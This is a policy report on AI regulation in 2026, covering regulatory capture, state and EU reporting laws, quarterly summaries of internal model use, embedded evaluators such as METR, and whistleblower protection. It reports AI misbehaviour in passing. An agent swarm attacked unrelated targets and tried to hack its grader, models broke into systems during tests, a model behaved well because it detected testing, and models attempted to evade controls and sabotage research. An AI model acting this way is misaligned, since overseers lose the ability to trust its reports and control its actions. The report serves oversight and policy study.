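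Testers also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Researchers at Fudan University found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed the threshold. A company that chooses both its tests and its thresholds therefore has a good deal of influence over whether its models are judged to have crossed them.

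### Hiring officials

Governments can hire AI experts, but companies can also hire people who know how government works. Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. They also mentioned that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

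A more recent case is Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the Trump administration and by September 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. None of these moves shows that anyone in office did a favour for a future employer. The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered, and several thought it would matter more once there were rules to interpret. A former official who knew how an agency read a particular clause could then be very valuable to a company.

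The shortage of independent experts makes industry influence hard to avoid. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry or hoped to work in it later. Some companies also pay for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise are somewhat less likely to propose extreme rules. This could be a sign of capture, or the staff could be proposing milder rules because they understand the technology better.

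### What ExxonMobil knew

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare them with the oil industry, which knew about climate change early. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. They averaged about 0.2°C of warming per decade and were at least as good as those of independent scientists. In public, ExxonMobil spent years stressing how uncertain climate science was, including in a 2000 advertisement called "Unsettled Science".

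The ExxonMobil case shows that a company can forecast a danger well and still tell the public something else, but it is a poor comparison for AI in other respects. ExxonMobil played down the danger of warming, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often talk about the dangers of AI. ExxonMobil's forecasts can be checked against decades of observations, while those of AI companies have a short and mixed record. Any university could also study the physics of warming, so governments had good projections of their own, and ExxonMobil's scientists published many of theirs in journals.

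The ExxonMobil precedent is less useful than it first seems for explaining how secret knowledge becomes influence over regulation, because governments had the facts about climate change and were still slow to act. ExxonMobil gained influence by casting doubt on known facts, which took money and a reputation for expertise rather than better data. An AI company could try the same thing, but it could also withhold facts that nobody else has.

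### Would regulation entrench the leaders?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025. After Jack Clark of Anthropic described AI in a post as a "real and mysterious creature", Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for the "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

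Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a statement about the company's work with the government. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that he still wanted a national standard. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sided with Anthropic.

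Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei published further proposals on 30 November 2026, including compulsory audits and a waiting period before a company could use a new model to build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that they made no sense for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

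A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for smaller companies. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. This is the barrier to entry that Stigler described. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects most laws written specifically for AI to have this effect, because large technology companies will help to write them. He would rather rely on general law on fraud, contracts and injury.

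Anthropic's June proposal avoids most of the problem by exempting small developers. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue. A start-up that adapts a downloaded model for hospitals would be exempt. The main barrier at the frontier is the cost of training a model, and one of Wei's interviewees thought the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

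Sacks's argument gets stronger if dangerous models become cheap to build. Anthropic wrote that the computing power needed for them may fall, and that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. Such a threshold could cover a small company with one very capable model. That might be right, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a start-up. But safety would then require the kind of rule Sacks fears, and a regulator would have to decide how much competition to give up for safety.

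Incumbents also haven't done much joint lobbying for strict rules, though we would expect it if they wanted a barrier to entry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the technology industry as having been remarkably unlikely to seek such protection in recent decades. It suggests that other groups threatened by AI, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, might seek it instead. They could capture an AI regulator without knowing anything about frontier models.

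### Public appeals and private lobbying

Executives have often asked for regulation in public. On 30 November 2026, alongside Amodei's proposals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact. Mostly the same people had backed Amodei's first appeal in September. VandeHei and Allen note that no new law passed in the 11 weeks between that appeal and the November calls.

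Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, thinks the appeals are misleading. In September he wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Neither OpenAI nor Ball answered the charge about audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents, and Ball said he wanted a policy because there was none.

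Bores is not a neutral witness, since he sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which parts of the industry fought. But Wei and colleagues had already found that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. OpenAI could consistently oppose audits in Massachusetts and want them in a federal law, because 50 different audit regimes would be a nuisance. But while Congress is passing nothing, a company can support only a federal law with little risk of having to comply with one.

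Three state bills make it possible to compare what companies wanted with what they got.

| Bill | Company positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. | Lawmakers weakened it and passed it. The governor vetoed it. |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. | The governor signed it after lawmakers had removed outside audits. |
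| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic's Clark at first criticised it as too broad. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version. | The governor signed it after negotiating smaller fines and terms closer to California's. |

Anthropic visibly influenced SB 1047. Lawmakers adopted its suggestion to limit the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. This may have been good advice or a favour to the industry, and the bill's supporters disagreed. The governor then vetoed the bill, as OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted, although his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

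Amodei counts SB 53, the RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both from 2025, largely require developers to publish and report what the leading companies already published or had promised to. One of Wei's interviewees had predicted this, suggesting that a large company may want the law to copy its existing practice so that it pays little more while its competitors have to catch up. A cautious legislature would also write such a law if it knew too little to demand anything else.

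The bills' history fits the fear that rules will be too weak much better than it fits Sacks's account. Companies came to support the bills as the requirements moved closer to what they already did, and the compulsory audits that Bores wanted were repeatedly dropped. Whether this counts as capture depends on whether audits in 2025 would have served the public. People could reasonably disagree about that, because few qualified auditors were available.

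### Money, China and party politics

Companies can also influence policy without inside knowledge. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that trains no frontier models, announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials read this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm and OpenAI's Brockman later backed a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Spending on this scale could explain much of what happened to the state bills, even if what companies knew played no part.

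It might explain the warnings as well. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said in June 2026 that the talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing", because both companies had just filed to sell shares. That may account for the timing, but OpenAI had been calling for an international authority with power over the pace of AI since 2023, three years before it filed.

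Competition with China gives American officials a reason to reject strict rules, whatever the companies want. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause." Companies have encouraged this view. Wei's interviewees often heard them cite a race with China to argue against regulation, and Anthropic used the race in its scenarios for 2028 to argue for export controls. But the government has its own intelligence on China and military reasons to worry, and it held to this position while several of the companies were asking it to slow everyone down.

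Party politics also affects whether a company's knowledge gives it influence. Anthropic had private information in the spring of 2026, when it alone had Claude Mythos Preview, but that did not make it one of the most powerful voices in Washington. The company was in an open dispute with the Pentagon, and Sacks's charge of fear-mongering had spread through the administration.

Officials did seem to respond to evidence they could check. Trump signed the June order on early access within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, after British testers and outside partners had tried the model themselves. The order went less far than Anthropic wanted, and the administration may have been heading that way already. But the order dealt mainly with hacking, the danger that Anthropic had chosen to demonstrate.

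## Laws that require developers to report

Some governments now require companies to report information about their models. California has done so since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules since August. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three give officials some information about how companies use models internally, but mostly in summaries that the companies write, and only the European rules call for a forecast.

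### The rule that Trump revoked

The United States had a federal reporting rule before any of these laws. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to demand reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to report their training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

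In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and requiring companies to declare large training runs planned for the next six months. Officials would then have known when a much larger run was planned, which outsiders did not know before Claude Mythos Preview. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. No federal law has replaced it.

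### Who has to report, and what

California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above it must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

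New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it moved the act closer to California's. The two laws still differ in ways that matter to a regulator. For example, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and lets the state office add reporting duties by rule.

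The EU covers more models, because its threshold is 10²⁵ operations and it has no minimum revenue. Developers who sign the code of practice give the EU AI Office a detailed report on each model they put on the market. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
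|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, with a link to New York | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Any developer of such a model on the EU market |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
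| Regular report on internal use | Summary, normally every three months | Summary, normally every three months | None on a fixed schedule |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Forecasts | Not required | Not required | Required of companies that sign the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

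A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The largest fine it could face in Europe is $600 million. A state could fine a company for several violations at once, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but neither state's fines would deter a leading developer that was determined to hide something.

The American definition of an incident is also narrow. Most kinds count only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the damage comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, nobody reported injuries or losses on that scale,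 so California probably had no right to a report on most of those breaches. The EU code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents in their own right, even if the company never releases the model.

Illinois has become the third state with such a law. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts in January 2027, but incident reporting and most other duties do not begin until 2028.

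### The quarterly summaries

Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are the closest thing in American law to a regular look at developers' internal models. In California, a large developer must summarize any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It must send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, the state office must agree to any different schedule.

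Three months is long compared with the release lag. If staff start using a model in the first week of January and the company reports at the end of March, the state learns of it almost three months late, when the company may be about to release the model publicly anyway. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 between reports.

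Neither law specifies what a summary must contain, so a company can leave out the models' names, their test scores and any evidence. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that neither state has a way to verify what a company writes. Both states also expect companies to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It surely covers Anthropic's decision to open Mythos Preview to its staff in February 2026, but it might not cover a model that 30 researchers use every day for their experiments.

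Internal models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large. The company decides by its own criteria which changes are big enough to disclose.

A summary could even leave out the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Both states count three kinds of danger as catastrophic: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping control. AI research automation is not on the list, so a company whose research had doubled in speed would have to mention this only if it assessed the speed-up as making one of those dangers more likely.

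It is also unclear which other government bodies can receive a summary. California restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them and exempts them from its public records law. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. New York's office may share summaries with other public bodies. CAISI might therefore receive a company's summary from New York but not from California.

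European law is vaguer about whether it covers purely internal models. Kwon and Casper argue that it usually does, because the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a recital treats a model inside such a system as being on the market. But they also read the code as requiring the detailed model report only when a company places the model on the market. Under that reading, the AI Office would get the company's general safety framework and any incident reports for an internal model. The two readings are hard to reconcile, since a model that counts as being on the market should also need the detailed report. A model that only staff in San Francisco use may fall outside the Act altogether.

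### Forecasts as well as test results

A test result describes a model that already exists, so it gives officials little time to prepare. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they set the thresholds at which a model might become catastrophically dangerous, but the laws don't require them to say when they expect a model to cross one.

The EU code requires companies that sign it to estimate, in their safety frameworks, when they expect to have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts produced with other developers. The company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it gives the AI Office the unredacted framework.

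This improves on the American laws, but a company can satisfy it with a range as wide as six months to three years. Because each company defines its own tiers, Google's date and OpenAI's may refer to different abilities. Companies may also go a year between scheduled reviews of their frameworks, and at the current rate time horizons grow about tenfold in that time. Even so, the AI Office can keep each estimate and compare it with what happens. Over several years, that would produce a dated record of what developers expected of their own models, which nobody has now.

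### Whether Congress will override the states

The state laws may not last, because a federal law can override them. In December 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

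The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and accept outside review. In exchange, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block an unsafe model, but as of September they had not published a text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

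Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes a simple override of state laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, which would cover the research automation that the state laws leave out. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and no federal law had overridden the state rules by early December.

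### Knowing what to ask for

Stronger powers would not help a regulator that doesn't know a model exists. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company, demands documents, and then checks whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal models. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into a model, what it can do and whether staff are using it. The company has those facts, and the regulator cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

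Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. But the department would first have to know whom to ask. A company could run a very capable model internally for years without sharing anything. Unless an employee spoke out, the department might not learn of the model until its release.

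New York solves part of the problem with a register of large developers. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state and to renew every two years. The state will publish a list of registered developers and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register. California has no such register. New York's will contain companies' owners and contact details but not their models, so officials won't be able to use it to find out which models a company has.

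Identifying the companies is easy now because it is widely known that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models this large. A company that raises $10 billion from investors, builds a powerful model and sells nothing would be harder to identify. With no revenue, it would not count as a large developer in either state, so it would not have to submit quarterly summaries or, in New York, register. It would also have no customers who might notice what its model could do. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover such a company because the proposal includes a separate threshold for research spending.

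The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. Developers often know this before training ends because they have to reserve the chips. It is less certain whether the requirement applies to a model that the company never intends to sell. Biden's rule also covered large computing clusters, which are much harder to hide than a model because they need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. A regulator could ask the suppliers about a cluster rather than relying only on the developer.

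### What researchers would add

Current laws mostly let companies decide what their reports contain. Charnock and colleagues proposed questions for the reports to answer, covering what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. They would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Under their proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would get a general version, and regulators would get the details.

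Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave it lower priority. That makes sense for judging safeguards, but it is a mistake for a government trying to measure the release lag, because METR's calculation at Anthropic depended on the date when most employees got access to each model.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what this does to human oversight. They recommend that governments find ways to collect four of them confidentially:

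- how much AI contributes to major decisions, such as whether to start a training run
- how often AI systems try to subvert the company's research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment
- how the company divides its computing power among different kinds of research work
- what share of research spending goes on computing power, with the rest going mostly on people

Each of these measures is ambiguous on its own. If a company spends $6 billion on computing power and $2 billion on researchers one year, then $14 billion and $2 billion the next, computing power's share of the combined spending rises from 75% to 87.5%. AI may be doing work that the company would otherwise have hired people for, or the company may have trained a bigger model. The first explanation becomes much more likely if most of the new computing power ran existing models on research tasks.

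Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could protect companies by collecting some of this information as industry-wide totals. With so few companies, totals would leave out a lot of useful detail. If five companies devote equal amounts of computing power to automated research and one doubles its amount, the total rises by only 20%. An official couldn't distinguish this from all five growing by 20%, which would call for a different response.

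### A sample quarterly report

A useful report could be short. The example below uses invented entries for a quarter ending on 30 September. Its fields draw on both sets of proposals, with a forecast added.

| Field | Sample entry | What a regulator could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models in wide use, with the date staff got access | One, since 10 August | The release lag for this model is already at least seven weeks |
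| Lead over the company's best public model, on a common index | 6 points | Internal work is about three to five months ahead, depending on the growth rate |
| Share of computing power spent running AI on research tasks | 24%, up from 15% | The company is probably automating more of its research |
| Share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviewed | 70%, down from 90% | Human checking is not keeping up |
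| Attempts by models to evade controls | 3, one of them serious | The safeguards need attention before release, and perhaps now |
| Chance of crossing the company's next cyber threshold within six months | 70%, up from 40% | Banks and utilities should speed up their repairs |

Officials would learn most by reading the fields together. More automated research with steady human review would suggest that the company was speeding up carefully. In the sample, automation has risen while review has fallen, so a flaw in the current model is more likely to reach the next one unnoticed. The number of evasion attempts is harder to interpret, because a rise from one to three could mean that the models have become less trustworthy or that the company has installed a better monitor.

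The forecast would become more useful with each report. A regulator could check after six months whether the company had crossed the threshold, and after a few years could tell which companies tended to be too confident. A sudden change would be informative even before then. If a company's forecast rose from 40% to 70% in three months, an official could ask what the company had seen to change its estimate.

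### Secrets, security and cost

Companies object that these reports would reveal trade secrets, such as the start of a new training run. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish rough or delayed figures and give the exact ones only to regulators or trusted outsiders. None of the sample fields describes a research method, so even a leak would harm a company less than a leak of METR's full report on Anthropic would. Under both state laws, a company that blacks out part of a document it has to publish must explain why and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

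The security objection is stronger, since a government office that holds confidential reports from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. A detailed account of a company's monitoring could also help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between describing how a company trains a model to behave well, which is generally safe, and describing the particular monitors that catch misbehavior. The sample report doesn't need to include either, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained it would still learn which company had the best unreleased model. The office would therefore need better security than most state agencies have.

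Cost is a smaller concern. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it, but they expect most of the expense to come from setting up the first report, because large developers already collect much of the information. The state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the quarterly summaries. New York will fund the running costs of its office by charging large developers.

### Choosing what to report

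The most serious objection is that a company can comply and still mislead. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify but think companies have little incentive to deceive, since regulators could later use a written record against them. This seems too optimistic. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 was more reassuring than its private one about how much AI had sped up its research. California and New York both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic could probably defend its wording on those grounds.

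California's wording may even give a company an incentive to assess less thoroughly, because it has to summarise only the assessments it makes. The company must follow its own published framework, which limits this incentive, but it also writes that framework.

Fixed fields would help because the regulator would know which figures to expect. If a company stopped reporting the share of changes that humans review, it would leave a blank, and an official could reasonably assume that the number had got worse. Under the current laws, the company can drop the subject from its next summary without anyone noticing.

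The company would still decide how to count. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has settled what qualifies as an attempt by an AI system to subvert research. A company could count a change as "reviewed by a human expert" whether an engineer spent an hour on it or approved it after a glance, and the report would show 70% either way.

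## Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and waiting periods

A company's report on itself can leave out whatever worries its staff. Outside evaluators working on site might notice what is missing, and an employee might disclose it. Governments could also make companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one, which would leave more time to find out what the new model can do.

### Evaluators inside the company

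Outside evaluators have usually had to work quickly and with little information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to think of those tests as audits.

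An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with ongoing access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to having embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other frontier developers. He was worried by the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He wanted evaluators to report incidents, examine how a company trains its models, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators.

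On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six can't share what they see, even with METR colleagues working on other projects at the company.

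Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes its promise that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

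OpenAI has offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers good choices with too little access:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than the one it had proposed.
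- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about internal-only models.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumors, but some facts, such as how much hiring contributed to Anthropic's early speed-up, are hard to learn except from employees.

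### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes an unflattering report may lose future work. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks whether such an auditor's business would "dry up".

METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could offend Anthropic and still have the money to operate. But it would still need Anthropic's permission for access to the company.

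Anthropic is also paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to act as an embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic thinks the money for embedded evaluators should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

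In September 2026 California passed one law creating a framework for independent verification organisations and another setting up a state register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would introduce verification organisations nationally. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and helped draft the bill, says that without government oversight, evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" to keep AI companies as customers. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but a company could still pick the most lenient licensed one. A regulator could prevent that by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers.

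### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

American nuclear plants come close to that arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at them since the late 1970s. It employs the inspectors and recovers most of its costs through mandatory fees from the plants. The inspectors can go almost anywhere on site, and staff aren't supposed to warn each other that one is coming. The commission has traditionally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, so that friendships don't bias their judgement.

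Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners instead. Regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has normally replaced the head of each team after five years. Federal law also bars a senior examiner from working for the bank for a year after leaving the regulator.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners |
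|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | The company | The regulator | The regulator |
| Usual team | 6 | 6 | 2 or more per site | Dozens at the largest banks |
| Length of stay | Ongoing | 4 months | Up to 7 years | About 5 years for the team's head |
| Who sees the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions | The public, except on security | The regulator and the bank |
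| Power behind them | Publicity | Publicity | The regulator can shut the plant | The regulator can give the bank orders |

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the banking comparison works against Anthropic. He says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. METR could not easily send more, because it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A team of six at each of the five leading American developers would take up more than 60% of them.

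Rotation would also be awkward, because an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI might know things that OpenAI's researchers would like to learn. A nuclear inspector who moves to another plant knows few secrets that would benefit the new plant. A one-year ban on joining a company the evaluator has evaluated, like the one for bank examiners, would be easier to introduce. It would also deal with a likely source of capture, since an AI company can offer an evaluator far more money than a nonprofit can.

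Even large teams with legal powers miss things. Dozens of examiners were assigned to JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion on positions the bank had told regulators little about. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 had found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. Six evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill could easily do the same.

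### Redactions and warnings

Anthropic's redactions protected its commercial secrets but left readers of METR's November report unable to check the main conclusion. METR can criticise redactions, which helps a little, but it must do so without revealing the redacted material. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

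The nuclear commission publishes most of its inspection reports. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank, but the agency that receives them can order the bank to change. At Anthropic, METR sees nearly everything but can't order changes, while officials with legal powers see a redacted version of the report. Giving the full report to a few officials with security clearance would largely fix this.

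METR has a right to publish, which is weaker than a duty to warn. If its staff found that a model in daily use was sabotaging research, a report could take weeks to write and redact, whereas a bank examiner who found a serious problem could phone a superior with legal powers the same day. Evaluators should have to warn a named agency of such a danger at once, without waiting for the company to agree on what to publish.

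*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed putting much of this into law. All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test their models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

That power would matter most when the evidence is unclear. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe. The model detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. OpenAI released the model anyway. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects officials to face disputed judgements like this one, but would still rather have a government make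 them than the company selling the model.

### What whistleblowers can safely say

An employee can warn officials at any time and can raise issues that no evaluator thought to ask about. Whether the law protects the employee depends on the subject of the warning, the employee's job and who receives the warning.

California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers them when they report a reasonable belief that their company has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve an illegal act, and it can come from internal models, because the law treats their use as a possible source of catastrophe. Employees must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over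 them or the power to investigate. Other employees in California have general protection if they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

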